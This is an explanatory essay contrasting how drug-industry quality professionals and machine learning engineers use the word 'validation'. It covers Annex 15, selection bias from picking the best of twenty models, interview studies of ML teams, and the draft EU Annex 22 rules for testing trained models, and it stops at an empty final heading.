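# What validation means to quality assurance professionals and to machine learning engineers

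## Two meanings of validation

In regulated industries such as drug manufacturing, validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use, with documented evidence gathered under a plan approved in advance. In machine learning, where software learns patterns from data, the word usually has the narrower meaning of scoring a model on data kept out of its training and using the score to decide what to change next. A drug maker's validation ends in a decision about release, while an engineer's validation run leads to another version of the model, often within hours.

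The two professions had little to do with each other for a long time, but they now work on the same products, such as software that reads X-rays and models that score bank loans. When a supplier tells a hospital that a model is "validated", the hospital may take this as a claim about its own patients, while the supplier may mean only that the model scored well on a slice of development data. What counts as evidence differs between the two meanings, and a decision to release an AI system can rest on either. To avoid confusion, it helps to use *quality validation* for the drug maker's activity and *tuning set* for the data that machine learning engineers call a validation set.

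### How quality professionals validate

Quality assurance is the part of quality management that gives people reason to believe a product will meet its requirements. Quality control tests the product, while quality assurance maintains the procedures and records that make the test results believable.

The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), a chapter of the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines, briefly describes how quality validation proceeds. It uses "qualification" for equipment and "validation" for processes, but the logic is the same for both. A vaccine refrigerator can serve as an example.

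Validation starts from the *intended use*, a written statement of what the system is for, which inputs it will handle and who will use it. For a vaccine refrigerator, the intended use might be storing vaccines at a walk-in clinic where nurses open the door forty times a day. From this the clinic draws up its user requirements, such as keeping every shelf between 2 and 8 °C through a working day. It then does a risk assessment to decide where to focus its testing. Some vaccines lose their potency if they freeze but look the same afterwards, so the clinic places extra sensors at the back wall, the coldest spot.

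Next the team writes a test plan, which the profession calls a protocol, and has it approved before any testing. The protocol lists what the team will measure and gives each measurement an *acceptance criterion*, or pass mark, such as "no sensor reads outside 2 to 8 °C for more than five minutes in seven working days". The team tests equipment in the order set by Annex 15: it compares the design with the requirements, checks the installation against the drawings, runs the equipment at its upper and lower limits, and finally runs it under normal working conditions.

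If the top shelf sits at 9 °C for twenty minutes on the third day, the team must record a deviation and investigate it fully. It cannot rerun the third day and file the better result instead. The team may change an acceptance criterion after testing has begun, but only if it records the change and justifies it scientifically. The responsible person may also let work move to the next stage while a deviation is still open, if a written assessment finds no significant effect on that stage.

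At the end, a report compares the results with the criteria, and the responsible person signs the release. From then on the refrigerator is under *change control*, the rule that the owner must record and assess any change to a validated system and retest where necessary. Such changes include a new compressor or a move to a warmer room. Annex 15 also calls for re-evaluation at intervals, because small changes add up. It no longer allows retrospective validation, in which a manufacturer uses old production records to show that a process was sound all along.

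*Verification* is narrower. It checks that a system meets its written specification, whether or not the specification is right. Suppose the specification had asked only for 5 °C at the centre of the refrigerator with the door shut. If a technician's probe reads 5 °C under those conditions, the refrigerator passes verification. It may still spoil vaccines in a clinic where the door opens forty times a day, and then it fails validation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction in terms of computer simulation, where verification checks that the equations are solved correctly and validation checks that they are the correct equations to solve.

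This procedure does not guarantee much statistical strength. For a manufacturing process, Annex 15 treats three consecutive batches made under routine conditions as a generally acceptable minimum, although the manufacturer must justify the number. A process that spoils one batch in five would produce three good batches in a row about half the time. This looks like weak evidence to an engineer used to test sets with thousands of items. Quality professionals reply that the three batches confirm what the manufacturer has already learned about the process during development, and that monitoring continues for as long as the product is made.

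### The machine learning loop

Jakeman and colleagues describe conventional simulation as starting from equations that express physical laws. In machine learning, the software instead learns a relation between example inputs and outputs. In most projects nobody writes down beforehand what the model should do with each possible input, so the examples serve as the specification. Engineers therefore have much less to verify the model against, and they rely almost entirely on measuring how well it performs.

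Engineers usually split their data into three sets for that measurement. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, describes the standard scheme. The training set is the data from which the model learns. Software compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Engineers use the tuning set during development to choose settings that training does not learn, such as the size of the network, and to decide which of several trained models to keep. The test set is kept out of development altogether and used to estimate how well the finished model performs. According to the overview, it is "ideally used only once", at the end of the project.

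When data are scarce, engineers use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the data into five parts, train a model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. They use the average of the five scores to choose the model's settings, so that average is no longer an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by choosing the settings in an inner loop and scoring the result in an outer loop, on data that the inner loop did not use. For studies at a single institution with too little data for a separate test set, *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends nested cross-validation as the minimum standard.

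After choosing a version, the engineer compares it with other people's models on a *benchmark*, a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule. Another model usually does better, so the engineer changes the data or the design and trains again, and may repeat this hundreds of times. The process requires no signature or statement of intended use. It often stops when the score stops rising or the deadline arrives.

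This is a sensible way to invent things, since a bad version wastes only some computing time, and quality systems leave room for something similar. NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* points out that medical device makers commonly build prototypes outside their formal quality system and write the specification once a prototype works. (This NSF is a testing and certification organisation, unrelated to the American science funder.) Regulators tolerate the practice because a reviewer can understand a conventional device from its final documents. A trained model is harder to understand that way because its behaviour can depend on the training data and on small choices in preparing them. NSF therefore wants manufacturers to record the development itself, including the designs they tried and how they tuned them.

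### Where the two practices came from

Between 1970 and 1973, hospital patients across the United States developed septicemia, a dangerous bloodstream infection, from contaminated intravenous fluids. Investigators linked the outbreaks to poor container closures and inadequate sterilization at several manufacturers, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2018). After inspecting the plants, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted that the companies could ensure sterility, and in 1976 it proposed special rules for such fluids. The FDA never finalized these rules, but they established the formal requirement that manufacturers validate critical processes such as sterilization, and the agency included that requirement when it revised its general manufacturing rules in 1978.

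GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) recounts how the contamination led to the view that testing the finished product was not enough. A sterility test uses up the bottle, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. If one bottle in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of twenty will come back clean 98 times in 100. Manufacturers turned to understanding and controlling the process. The FDA published a general guideline on process validation in 1987. Its 2011 replacement treats validation as a task that runs from process design through commercial production.

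Statisticians began using held-out data for a different reason. A formula fits the sample it came from better than it will fit the next one, so its errors on the original sample underestimate its errors on new data. Mervyn Stone's classic 1974 paper, *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, names two tasks in its title. Machine learning engineers use the tuning set to choose a model and the test set to assess the chosen one.

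The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did much to shape benchmarks. From the 1980s it organised its funding of speech recognition around shared tasks. Research teams trained their systems on common recordings, and a government standards bureau scored them all in the same way on recordings it had held back. The scores let DARPA compare teams fairly and track progress from year to year. They helped it decide which methods deserved more money, not whether a system was ready for use with patients.

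Quality validation grew out of distrust of tests on the finished product. A drug manufacturer would consider evaluating a model on a test set to be that kind of test, yet in many machine learning projects it is the main evidence available.

### Twenty models and one lucky score

Suppose that an engineer trains twenty versions of a model, and that all twenty have a true accuracy of exactly 90%: given an endless supply of cases, each would get nine in ten right. The engineer does not know this. Each version gets a score on a tuning set of 1,000 items, and the luck of the draw pushes each score up or down. The typical size of that luck is the standard error:

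√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

If the models' errors are independent, the highest of twenty such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, using the normal approximation. That is 1.87 × 0.95, or nearly 1.8 points. The top-scoring model will therefore score about 91.8%, although it is no better than the other nineteen.

Real models trained on similar data tend to get the same hard items wrong, so their scores are correlated and the best score is inflated by less than if the models were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls to about 1.3 points. The excess grows with more candidates, and with two hundred independent versions the best score would be roughly two and a half points too high.

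If the requirement is 91% and none of the twenty models truly meets it, each model still has about a 16% chance of passing a single test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 97%.

The engineer can accept all this during development. Some version has to go forward, and choosing the top scorer is on average no worse than choosing blindly. If the versions differ in true accuracy, one with a higher score is more likely to be among the better ones. If all twenty models are equally accurate, the choice does no harm, and only the winner's score is wrong. The test set is there to correct that score, because the same model will average 90% on 1,000 fresh items.

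A quality auditor who receives 91.8% as evidence for release will recognise an old abuse. Drug laboratories used to test a lot repeatedly until one sample fell within the specification, then accept the lot on that result. BioPharm International calls this practice, "testing into compliance", the most significant abuse of statistical methods in the field, and dates the industry's major trouble over such results to a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and the drug maker Barr Laboratories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) reported the FDA's guidance against testing into compliance. The European Commission likewise rejects repeatedly cleaning and retesting equipment until the residues are low enough.

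The parallel is imperfect because the twenty models are different, and trying them all is legitimate in a way that retesting one bad lot is not. But testing twenty equally good models once each and reporting only the highest score has the same statistical effect as testing one lot twenty times and reporting only the highest result. The auditor would ask to see the other nineteen scores and to know who set the pass mark and when.

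Careful machine learning engineers agree with the auditor on this point. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* warns of the same optimistic bias when one dataset is used both to select a model and to evaluate it. The professions differ more over enforcement. An engineer who adjusts the model after seeing a disappointing test score has turned the test set into a tuning set, even if the file is still labelled "test", and often there is no record of this. A quality system would treat the disappointing score as a deviation and require an investigation.

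An engineer should be able to satisfy both professions by freezing the winning model, writing down the acceptance criterion, obtaining 1,000 new items, testing the model on them once and reporting the result whatever it is. The result still applies only to cases like those in the sample. External validation tests how the model performs on other people and in other places, and construct validity concerns whether the items measure the ability they are supposed to measure.

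### Attempts to settle the word

*Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, a 2020 study of papers on deep learning in medical imaging, found that 58.7% of them used "validation" for the tuning step alone. Papers in journals with higher impact factors were slightly more likely to mean the final test. According to the study, it is doubtful that anyone could impose one usage, because the tuning sense is standard in machine learning and the testing sense is common everywhere else.

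Regulators have to use "validation" strictly because the word has a legal definition. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that want to market medical devices containing AI, cites a device regulation that defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use "can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA notes that the AI community often uses the word for data curation or model tuning. The agency keeps the legal meaning and advises companies not to call training and tuning "validation" in their submissions.

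The FDA also defines two related terms. "Development" covers training, tuning and the evaluation of tuning, and engineers often call this last step internal testing. "Test data" means only data used for verification and validation. A company that reports good results from "internal testing" may therefore be describing a product that is still in development by the FDA's definition.

The guidance is non-binding and still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that finishing it was among the FDA's top priorities for the coming twelve months. A rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 replaced most of the regulation behind the definition with a reference to ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar and has promised to update the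 citations.

Others have proposed their own vocabularies. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Historical Organization and Proposal for Dataset Terminology Clarification in Deep Learning* (2024) summarises a review that recommends "training", "validation (or tuning)" and "test" for medical papers, which keeps the ambiguous word but adds a gloss. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends naming the procedure, such as five-fold cross-validation or prospective validation, and avoiding the bare word. For wearable sensors, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) divided the work into the three parts named in their title, *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. The draft Annex 22 to the European manufacturing rules also has a glossary.

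In 2025 a working group of laboratory physicians, engineers and public officials took up the problem under the name *Clarifying Validation*. At its first meeting, the group concluded that no universal definition of validation exists. In April, April Khademi of the University of Toronto recommended separating "tuning" from "validation" and said that engineers typically validate a model after locking it. In the standard machine learning textbook scheme, validation comes before the model is locked, so engineers evidently disagree among themselves too. Brandon Gallas of the FDA was more concerned with recording how and when a team made its labels, training data and tuning decisions. According to the group's slides, the US rules for clinical laboratories do not use the word "validation". Those rules require a laboratory to establish or verify "performance specifications" such as accuracy and precision.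 By June the group had finished editing a manuscript, which it planned to submit in July.

With better labels, readers of the twenty-model report would at least see that the 91.8% came from a tuning set, but the test would still be missing. *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment*, a paper on methods for judging safety risks, counts a method as validated for a stated context of use when it meets criteria set beforehand in five areas, including technical reliability and the handling of uncertainty. Validation can't be inferred afterwards from one summary statistic. As an example, the paper suggests sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.80 each on external data, meaning that the method catches at least 80% of true cases and clears at least 80% of the rest. This is validation in the quality assurance sense, with machine learning's measurements used as criteria.

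### Evidence that does not fit the claim

An *assurance gap* is a decision to release or use a system based on evidence that does not support the claim being made. For example, a hospital might buy a model because it "exceeds 91% accuracy" when the model was chosen from twenty candidates for having the highest score, which was inflated by luck. Testing the model on new data would reveal the error with little effort.

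Even when a test has no flaws, other gaps remain. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, finds that people often treat strong performance on past records as proof of clinical value. High accuracy gives little assurance that a model improves doctors' decisions or stays reliable when the patients change. According to the review, detailed guidance for evaluating clinical AI exists, but researchers apply it inconsistently and hardly anyone enforces it.

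Quality paperwork can also leave a gap. If the refrigerator had been tested only with its door shut, its file could be complete and signed, with a steady 5 °C recorded at the centre, and still not show whether it would hold that temperature in a busy clinic, where staff often open the door.

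## What interviews and surveys show about the two professions

An assurance gap may come from carelessness or from honest disagreement about what a test result is for. The most direct way to find out would be to interview quality professionals and machine learning engineers about the same system and compare their answers, but none of the main studies did this. Most look only at machine learning teams. Those that make a comparison use software engineers, who share some habits with quality professionals, such as writing requirements and planning tests, but often work without a regulator.

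### Early studies of teams and papers

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people from 28 organisations that were putting machine learning into products. Of the interviewees, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. Most of the others were managers, operations staff or experts in the product's field.

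Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and then designed a product around it. Another thirteen started with the product, but even their model teams often received no clear requirements. In one crop analysis project, the team could not decide which data were in scope because it did not know what domain the model would serve. A quality professional would say that nobody had written down the intended use. The requirements that did reach model teams mostly concerned accuracy and data security. Without an acceptance criterion, engineers had trouble deciding when a model was good enough, and some teams relied on occasional "ad-hoc inspections".

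Responsibility for the finished product was just as unclear. Model teams often considered their work done once they had delivered a model with a measured accuracy, and in several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either. Five participants described companies that passed the testing to an existing quality assurance department with no experience of machine learning products. The word "performance" also caused confusion, because data scientists used it for accuracy while many software engineers took it to mean response time.

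Ten participants read a draft of the study and generally agreed with it. However, the sample has few managers and no clients, and several organisations are represented by only one person each.

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined how models were evaluated in 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation. Readers of most of these papers therefore could not tell whether a new model's lead was due to chance.

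Research papers usually have a different purpose from validation reports, so this is less of a failing than it looks. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a learning method and evaluating an application. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods learns better can reasonably compare their accuracy on the same test set. But a product developer who takes the winning score as evidence that the model is fit for use needs several further assumptions. One is that all errors are equally serious, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement lowers accuracy as much as missing one who is crossing the road. Another is that the test data resemble the data in use.

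The paper also describes a conflict of method. Software engineers can read their tests and often write them, whereas machine learning engineers are supposed to avoid looking at the test data so that it doesn't influence their design. Quality professionals are closer to software engineers, since they write the protocol themselves. Each rule suits its own product, because an engineer can fit a model to particular test items without improving it, which is much harder to do with a product like a refrigerator.

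Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on published papers. Engineers may run many checks that they never publish, so the study's figures reflect what the field rewards people for reporting, and only indirectly what engineers do.

### The 2026 studies

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, proposed a list of 30 properties that a team could test in a model, such as robustness, response time and fairness. Software engineers call such properties quality attributes. To check the list, the researchers surveyed people at a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and received 22 complete responses. Of the respondents, 54.4% were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them.

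Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers to the survey question about which properties people test. Latency and bias followed with about 6% each, and most other properties came up only once or twice. All 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes leads to earlier detection of problems.

The survey is weak evidence of a divide between the professions. It was small and by invitation only, and the wording of its last question encouraged agreement. The question about testing covered what people "do (or should)" test, so the answers don't separate what they test from what they think they should test. Respondents unfamiliar with "quality attributes" may simply never have studied software architecture. Lewis co-wrote both the survey and the 2021 interview study, so the two are not fully independent. Still, the unanimous answer is evidence against the idea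 that these practitioners reject broader testing on principle.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. They then surveyed 80 other practitioners. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's work was good.

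Teams commonly grade these agents by running tests that human programmers had already written for the software. According to the interviewees, those tests became the standard because they were available. Some were incomplete or out of date and would reject a valid solution, or even a better one. Running the tests verifies an agent's work but doesn't validate it, because nobody has established that passing them means the work is good.

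Interviewees had other reasons to distrust their scores. One said that running the same version twice could give different results, and that they could not tell whether chance or a design flaw was responsible. Another said that public benchmarks stopped being a useful reference within about three months because developers optimised for them. Some agents also changed when the supplier updated the underlying model, even though the team had altered nothing. Change control relies on a system's owner knowing when it changes, and these teams did not always know.

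The same study found practices that a quality professional would recognise. Teams increasingly defined their evaluation before building, and 75% of survey respondents rated it effective to design the validation before giving an agent its task. The purpose still differs from that of quality assurance, because the teams use these evaluations mainly to guide the next version, as engineers use a tuning set. The findings are also limited because 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the survey asked people to rate conclusions that the researchers had already drawn.

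*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 publicly available evaluation harnesses, the software that feeds benchmark items to a model, scores the answers and reports the result. Only five (8.8%) alerted users when a score had fallen since the last run, and only 13 (22.8%) quantified the uncertainty of a score, so engineers using most of the harnesses have to add error bars themselves if they want them.

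Zhao and colleagues also classified 16,560 problem reports and requests from the harnesses' users. Missing features accounted for 24.3%, poor documentation for 20.3% and missing input checks for 17.2%. This evidence covers tools rather than opinions, and it excludes companies' internal systems. A missing function may also reflect a lack of time more than a lack of interest.

### Why the practices differ

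*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research up to 2021, traces benchmarking to problems in funding and judging research, which had little to do with product safety. The study combined interviews, archives and computational analysis. In the field's first decades, funders gave large grants with little oversight, and researchers split into camps that could not agree on what counted as progress. Funding shrank when the promised results did not arrive. From the late 1980s the US government reorganised the field around benchmarks. Researchers could then compare systems by how accurately they predicted on the same examples, without settling whether a good system should also be explainable or fit a theory.

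Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation, which applies a few standard measures and gives a quick answer. They contrast it with "organic" evaluation, in which scientists slowly reach a consensus through peer review and by using or ignoring each other's work. They give clinical medicine as an example of a field that needs formal evaluation, and a drug maker's protocol fits their definition. In both drugs and AI, a government agency (the FDA for drugs, DARPA for AI) pressed for formal evaluation after losing confidence in the people doing the work.

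Other histories add competition and the field's size to the explanation. Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024) traces benchmarking from an early shared dataset through the government programme of the 1980s to the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language processing researchers, describes an earlier period when researchers all knew one another and judged a demonstration by whether it amazed them. As the field grew, they could no longer keep track of progress through personal acquaintance and came to rely on tables of scores instead.

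A shared score can also overcome prejudice against a method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma that once surrounded deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Striking results on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, began to change people's minds. Comparing deep learning with other methods would have been much harder if each project had been required to state its own intended use and pass marks.

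Career pressures reinforce the habit. Hutchinson and colleagues mention the pressure to show "state of the art" results, and Kyunghyun Cho, another contributor to *Perspectives*, thinks evaluation would improve if researchers stopped trying to maximise their number of publications. Companies now have a similar incentive. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Developers can choose benchmarks on which their models do well, and scores selected this way are weaker evidence of which model is better.

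Another explanation is that engineers often cannot write realistic requirements before they have seen the data. In the interviews by Nahar and colleagues, one manager wanted to promise a product with no false positives, which the data scientist knew was impossible. Nineteen participants said that the uncertainty of model building made projects hard to schedule. A quality professional could reply that drug makers face the same uncertainty and deal with it by experimenting before they write the protocol.

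Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a synthesis of research on software development, describes a way to write such a requirement. It consists of a set of evaluation data, a list of measures and a threshold for each measure. Because the data are only a sample, an inadequate version can pass by luck, so the team also fixes a limit, δ, on that risk:

P(accept the version | the version is inadequate) ≤ δ

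In the twenty-model example, each model with 90% true accuracy had about a 16% chance of passing a 91% requirement. To keep that risk to no more than 5% for any model whose true accuracy is below 91%, the team would have to require a score of about 92.5% on 1,000 new items. This is an acceptance criterion in the quality assurance sense, built only from ordinary machine learning measurements. The team needs data to write it but can do so before the model is finished.

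Who suffers the consequences of a failure probably matters as well. A drug maker that ships contaminated fluid can expect a recall and an inspection, while a researcher whose model does worse in practice than on the test set usually keeps the publication. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to evaluate honestly when they belong to the community that will live with the model. One of Lyu's interviewees said of known dangers that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". These remarks fit the explanation, but no study here compares teams that suffer the consequences of failure with teams that do not.

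### How deep the divide goes

Machine learning researchers disagree about measurement. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, criticises the common habit of reporting a few scores from a single training run and lists eight practices that violate statistical principles. Researchers in the field also reviewed 445 benchmarks and found fault with them. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning research should centre on ideas, and objects that small changes in the test set or the random starting point can outweigh a reported gain. It proposes experiments tailored to each idea, which would improve the science but would not help a hospital decide whether to buy a product.

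Looser rules also have a serious defence. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statisticians advised locking test sets away, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. In theory this should have made the scores useless as a guide to progress, yet the field advanced quickly. The defence works best when scores are used to rank methods, because a ranking can stay correct even if every score is somewhat too high. But a hospital that needs 91% accuracy depends on the score itself.

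Some quality professionals want less paperwork, and the FDA's guidance on computer software assurance partly allows this by letting manufacturers match their testing and records to the risk. Describing the two professions as opposed camps therefore exaggerates how much their beliefs differ. The studies give better support for a difference in working conditions, since many model teams have no written intended use, no agreed pass mark and no duty to test the whole product.

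Even that conclusion comes almost entirely from people outside quality assurance. Nahar and colleagues list the role of each of their 45 participants, and none is a quality role. Lyu's 20 interviewees were scientists, engineers and managers. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) come closer to the people who rely on test results, but they chose their 19 interviewees for having used, or decided not to use, benchmarks at work, not for their experience with quality systems. The quality departments that inherited machine learning products in the 2021 study appear only in other people's accounts. Nobody asked those departments what the model teams had told them or what they would have needed to test the product properly.

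## Drug manufacturing: the draft European rules for trained models

In July 2025 European regulators published draft rules that apply the drug industry's idea of validation to machine learning. The six-page draft, *Annex 22*, would join Annex 15 in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, prepared it with a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft covers trained models that manufacturers use in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

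A camera that inspects tablets is a convenient example for following the draft, because the draft's own examples include "accept" and "reject" decisions, types of defect and a change in lighting. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace the people who pick damaged tablets off a belt. A camera will photograph each tablet, and a trained model will accept or reject it.

### From intended use to pass mark

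The manufacturer begins by describing the intended use. The description must cover the images the model will receive, including rare variations and likely faults in the input. For the camera, these might be dusty tablets, tablets lying on edge, two tablets touching, and a lamp that dims with age. An expert in the tablet process is responsible for the description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

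Where relevant, the manufacturer divides these inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material or type of defect. A model can have a high average score and still miss most hairline cracks if nearly all the test defects were large chips. Machine learning engineers also break down their results by subgroup, but usually no rule requires them to choose the groups before they see the scores.

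The process expert then sets the acceptance criteria. The draft suggests familiar machine learning measures, such as sensitivity (here the share of defective tablets that the model rejects) and specificity (the share of good tablets that it accepts). Pass marks can differ between subgroups, so the company might tolerate more missed specks of colour than missed cracks. The company approves the pass marks before the test, as with the vaccine refrigerator. Some of the model teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed had no such targets.

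A clause headed "No decrease" requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A benchmark compares a model with other models, but here the company has to compare the model with the people on the tablet line, which requires knowing how well they perform. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this. That is a practitioner's judgement and not a survey result, but it is easy to believe, because measuring it would mean slipping known defective tablets into normal production and counting how many the inspectors catch.

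The rule's strictness also depends on how well the old process worked. If the inspectors miss 5% of defects, a model that misses 3% satisfies the rule, even if 3% is too many for a tablet whose coating controls how quickly the drug is released. In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) also warned that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible.

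### Counting defective tablets

The draft requires the test set, and every subgroup in it, to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but it gives no number. The number depends on what the company wants to claim. Suppose that the model must miss fewer than 1% of defective tablets, and that the company wants to be 95% confident of this. In the simplest plan, it shows the model *n* defective tablets and allows no misses. A model that misses a share *p* of defective tablets in the long run will catch all *n* with probability

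(1 − p)^n

A model that misses exactly 1% is just inadequate, and the company wants such a model to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 defective tablets, and the model must reject every one. As a rule of thumb, the number of tablets is three divided by the permitted miss rate. A limit of 5% requires 59 tablets, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Such a test provides much more statistical evidence than the three consecutive batches of Annex 15.

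The result applies only to the mix of defects in the sample. If the 299 tablets are 179 chipped, 100 cracked and 20 discoloured, a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the model misses less than about 3% of cracked tablets and less than about 14% of discoloured ones. To make the 1% claim separately for four kinds of defect at two sites, the company needs 299 tablets for each of the eight combinations, or 2,392 in all.

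Because the camera must pass in every subgroup, running eight tests does not make a lucky pass more likely. A model that is inadequate in even one subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing all eight. Testing twenty models did make a lucky pass more likely, because the engineer needed only one of them to pass by chance.

Good models will often fail this test, though. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 tablets. Even with a miss rate of 0.1%, it would pass in one subgroup about 74% of the time and in all eight about 9% of the time. To give good models a better chance, the company can test 473 tablets and allow one miss, or test 628 and allow two, but it must choose the plan in advance. If it starts with 299 tablets and switches to the 473-tablet plan only after seeing a miss, the chance of passing a model that misses 1% rises from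 5% to about 7.6%.

Collecting the 299 cracked tablets could easily cost more than training the model. If one tablet in 2,000 is cracked, the company will have to inspect about 600,000 to find them. An engineer short of examples might generate artificial images or photograph the same tablet several times. The draft advises against generated test data unless the company can fully justify it, and it generally rules out testing on physical objects that developers have already used in training. The formula also assumes that the tablets are independent examples of the defects that will occur in use, so 299 tablets damaged by one worn punch on the same morning would be closer to a single observation.

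Wrong labels can also spoil the test. If someone has labeled a sound tablet as cracked, a model that correctly classifies it as sound is scored as missing a crack, and under a zero-failure plan that one error fails the whole test. The draft therefore calls for checking the labels, for instance by having several experts review them independently.

### Locked data and separate staff

Machine learning textbooks tell engineers to keep test data out of development, and the draft turns this advice into controls an inspector can check. The company may collect its test tablets after development has ended, or set them aside before training begins. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have access to them. A log must record every access and change, and no copies may exist elsewhere.

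The company must also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The draft does not limit the company to a single test, but this record would reveal testing into compliance. A model that truly misses 1% of defects has about a 40% chance of passing at least once if the company tests it ten times, with 299 fresh tablets each time.

The draft rules do not allow people who have seen the test data to train the same model. If a company is too small to keep the two roles separate, someone who has seen the data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. By contrast, in a small machine learning team, one person may well collect the data, train the model and test it.

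Like Annex 15, the draft requires the company to approve a test plan beforehand and investigate any deviation from it. The company must also investigate any omission of test data. An engineer who found a dozen blurred photographs might delete them and run the script again. Under the draft, the company would have to give a reason for leaving them out, since the camera may produce blurred photographs on dusty days.

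The draft also requires the system to record which features of an image contributed to each decision, for example as a heat map, and a reviewer to judge whether those features make sense. If the map highlights the edge of the tray, the model may have learned to recognise the tray used to photograph the defective tablets. When the model's confidence in a result is low, the draft suggests considering an "undecided" result.

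Once the camera is working, it comes under change control. This also covers the physical objects in the images, so a new coating colour counts as a change, just as retraining the model does. After a change, the company must retest the model or fully justify not retesting it. The company must also monitor whether incoming images still match the intended use.

Engineers could easily adopt much of this. It takes a few hours to write down the pass mark, choose the subgroups, log each use of the test set and list the excluded items, and these steps would have exposed the inflated 91.8% in the twenty-model example. Separating staff, collecting rare defects and measuring human inspectors take far more work. A team that only wants to know which of two designs is better would gain little from this extra work.

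The detailed rules on test data are contested even within the drug industry. ISPE accepts that test data must be independent, but it would delete most of the instructions on how to achieve this because they "may be very difficult to apply in practice". Its suggested wording on staff still keeps the access controls, the log and the ban on copies. The dispute is partly about how much detail belongs in a regulation, and less about whether the precautions make sense.

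The draft gives much less guidance on how a model should be trained. It has two sections on test data and none on training data, which is odd because the profession learned to distrust tests on the finished product. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) told Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, that most comments on the draft were requests for a section on training data and bias. Cuddy replied that the drafting group was considering the best approach.

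### A tuning set called "validation"

The draft's glossary defines "Validation dataset (in AI)" as the data that developers use to work out how best to train the model, which is a tuning set. The definition ends with the stray words "size smaller than the training set", which ISPE asked the regulators to clarify. The main text also uses the machine learning sense, for example when it bars test data from the "development, training or validation of the model". But the clause on labelling uses the usual GMP sense when it mentions "validated equipment". Both senses therefore appear within six pages, while the step that quality professionals would call validation is called "acceptance testing".

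ISPE warned that readers would confuse the tuning step with the validation of computer systems under Annex 11, which the draft supplements. It offered a definition of "tuning data" instead. It also objected to "test data", because "test" in a drug factory often means a formal, regulated procedure. EMA and the FDA are trying to agree on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms. They expected to publish it in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting of its data steering group.

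### Same input, same output

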